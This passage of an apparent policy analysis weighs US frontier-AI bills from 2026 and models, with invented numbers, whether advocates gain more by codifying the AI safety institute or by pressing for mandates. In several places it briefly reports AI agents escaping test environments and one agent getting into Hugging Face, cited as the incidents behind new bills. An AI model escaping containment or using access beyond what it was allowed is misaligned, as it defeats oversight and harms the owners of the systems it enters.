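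S. 3952 seems to have influenced which agency Cantwell chose for the job more than why she wanted it done. Her framework relies on NIST, which her earlier bill would have strengthened. But Roll Call notes that safety concerns had grown sharply in the months between the bill and the framework, and the framework mentions agents escaping test environments, as models did in July. The public learned of those escapes from the companies, not the institute. Cantwell also published the framework a month before an election that put her in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and as a list of principles it commits her to less than a bill would.

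The first of Representative Lori Trahan's three steps was the June draft with Jay Obernolte, who had supported a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. LawAI attributes Trahan's willingness to back a bill to Claude Mythos. In their Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors wrote that the president's new 30-day voluntary review was widely accepted as "an important step", then asked whether the law could keep up. Under the stepping-stone argument, lawmakers would use a voluntary program in this way. However, the president had signed the order only two days earlier, so the sponsors could not have learned anything about testing from the program.

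The second step was the FRONTIER Act in July. It overrode less state law than the June draft and added fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says participating state attorneys general could also enforce. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill closed a loophole. The June draft counted only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties.

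Pressure from advocates seems to have contributed to the sponsors' seven-week rewrite of the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation had aimed advertisements at Trahan over the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had rewritten it after "substantial engagement and feedback".

Trahan's third step, taken without Obernolte, was the November 19 summary of a stronger version. The July bill had already reduced the institute's role by giving a new under secretary the power to license auditors. Trahan's bills became stronger without building on the codification language.

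Advocacy groups asked Congress to codify the institute in 2024, but in September 2026 they asked for binding standards. In the letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers as the reasons for acting. The groups may not have changed their minds much, because in 2024 they were writing jointly with Amazon and Microsoft and could ask only for what those companies would sign.

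Safety advocates' older campaign to codify the institute still matters to their newer campaign for mandates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must check developers' compliance at first because there is no independent private market for this work. If that is right, a mandate needs public testers from the day it takes effect.

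The July break-ins also prompted other lawmakers to act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new provisions on containing models after OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety in November and cited the same events. Voluntary work came first in all of these cases, but it mainly gave some of the drafters an agency to name, and the incidents better explain the change.

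### A model of the choice

Whether to codify first depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the codification bill passes if advocates work for it.
- *v* is the safety value of that bill by itself.
- *w* is the safety value of a mandate.
- *c* is how far the mandate's chance falls because advocates spent effort on codification.
- *d* is how far passing the codification bill raises the mandate's chance, or lowers it if *d* is negative.

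Codifying first is the better choice if

*p*(*v* + *dw*) > *cw*

The left side is the expected gain from the codification campaign, including its effect on a later mandate, and the right side is the loss from neglecting the mandate in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mandate is worth 100 points and codification 10. The codification bill has a 60 percent chance of passing. The mandate has a 20 percent chance if advocates concentrate on it and 15 percent if they don't. Pressing for the mandate is then worth 20 points on average. If codification has no effect on the mandate's chance, codifying first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.15 × 100, or 21 points. If passing the bill raises the mandate's chance by 5 percentage points, the total is 24, and if it lowers it by 5, the total is 18.

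The choice flips when *d* equals *c*/*p* − *v*/*w*, which here is about −1.7 percentage points. Codification therefore doesn't have to help the mandate, but it has to do almost no harm. The flip point moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Changed assumption | Codify first only if it changes the mandate's chance by more than |
|---|---|
| None | −1.7 points |
| Supporting codification takes nothing from the mandate campaign | −10 points |
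| It takes twice as much from the mandate campaign | +6.7 points |
| The codification bill has only a 30 percent chance | +6.7 points |
| Codification is worth 5 and not 10 | +3.3 points |
| The bill also overrides state laws worth 15 | +13.3 points |

The last row matters most for negotiators. If a voluntary bill removes state laws that are more valuable than the bill itself, it has to make a federal mandate much more likely just to make up for the loss.

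The mandate's timing and quality also matter. Suppose codification doesn't change the chance of a mandate but delays it by a year, which lowers its value to 80. Codifying first then falls to 19.2 points, slightly worse than pressing for the mandate. If practice at the institute instead makes the eventual mandate a fifth better, the total rises to 22.8. The two effects are about the same size, and both occurred with the automatic-braking rule, which came years late but was much stricter.

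### What the evidence says about the inputs

Codification is more likely to pass than mandates, but an estimate of 60 percent may be too high. The House science committee approved the codification bill unanimously, yet the 2024 version advanced no further after passing a Senate committee.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. But modest laws can still be binding. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed SB 53, which is weaker but binding, a year later. Advocates who press for a mandate and lose may still get a weaker binding law, a benefit the model leaves out.

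The hardest factor to estimate is how codifying the institute would affect the chances of a later mandate. Hashim warned that Anthropic's October draft could "slam" the policy window shut and forestall stronger rules. The 2026 drafts have not done so, since stronger ones followed within weeks or months. But none of these drafts became law, and legislators who have just voted for an AI act have more reason to think the job is done than those who have only read a draft.

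Advocates can judge *c* best because they know what a campaign requires of them. Signing a letter for S. 3952 takes an afternoon, so the second row of the table applies. They should sign unless they expect serious harm to the mandate. A year of lobbying is much harder to justify.

### Packages

A single bill could codify the institute, guarantee its funding, require developers that stop cooperating to give it access, and leave state law in place. It would be harder to pass than codification alone, but judging by the model, it could be worth trying even if it were much harder.

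Suppose the access clause is worth 30 points. The package, which includes codification, is then worth 40, and a later full mandate would add the remaining 70. If the package passes, its expected value is 40 + 0.15 × 70, or 50.5 points. If it fails, advocates still have the 15 points from the chance of a later mandate. The package therefore has a higher expected value than codification alone if its chance of passing is more than about 17 percent, even though codification has a 60 percent chance. If officials would find a way to stop the access clause from taking effect half the time, the package would need about a 26 percent chance of passing.

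Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that legislators can assemble such a package. One title of the bill covered the institute, audits and state law. The draft had no way for its voluntary testing to become compulsory, and it included three years of preemption as a concession.

A funding floor is hard to write into law because an authorization only permits Congress to spend, and a separate law has to provide the money each year. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the institute for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, or about ten times its regular budget, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Fees would be more reliable if the law let the institute spend them directly. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, each with at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If each paid $20 million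 a year, the institute would have its $100 million, and the fee would be at most 0.6 percent of a company's average annual AI spending.

Leaving state law alone would be the hardest part to win, because preemption is a large part of what the industry and many Republicans want from a federal bill. SAFE's sponsors chose not to offer preemption. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards. LawAI opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

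If advocates have to give way on preemption, they could insist that it take effect only when the federal duties do. This would avoid the gap that Khan warned about, in which state rules disappear before federal ones work. It would also give companies that want a single national standard a reason to help the institute get ready.

### January 2027 and the 18-month wait

The current Congress is almost over, and any bill it hasn't passed by early January lapses, so the sponsors of S. 3952 and the FRONTIER Act would have to start again. Semafor described the Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027, but talks on it had stalled by the end of September. Trahan hasn't yet published the full text of her revised bill, and SAFE's sponsors are still asking for comments on their outline. Advocates will therefore mostly be choosing what to ask of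 the next Congress.

Democratic control makes it easier to get a strong bill through committee, and Cantwell would have much influence over which AI bills the Senate considers, but it does less to make a bill become law. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune said in September that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", while President Trump saw no need for Congress to act. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the seven Republicans in the new House caucus would almost certainly be far too few, even if they all supported a mandate. Advocates' best chance may be to attach a package to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense bill, or to have one ready when the next serious incident changes his mind.

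That is a reason to start with the package and keep codification as a fallback. Codification has supporters in both parties and could probably pass in 2028 about as easily as in 2027, but the attention the summer's break-ins attracted may not last. Waiting is risky, though, because the institute has no statutory protection and the White House has already stopped its model reports.

Even after enactment, most of the duties in the SAFE draft would not start for another 18 months. If the president signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, a few weeks before the next president takes office. If advocates had to wait for that president and it became law in March 2029, the duties would begin in September 2030.

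An 18-month delay is reasonable if the institute uses it to hire testers and build secure computing, which requires money from the first day. The institute would build capacity first, but the law would already set the date when testing becomes mandatory. Access to models could start sooner, as it would under S. 2938, because it needs no agreed test. A long wait gives companies time to lobby for an extension.
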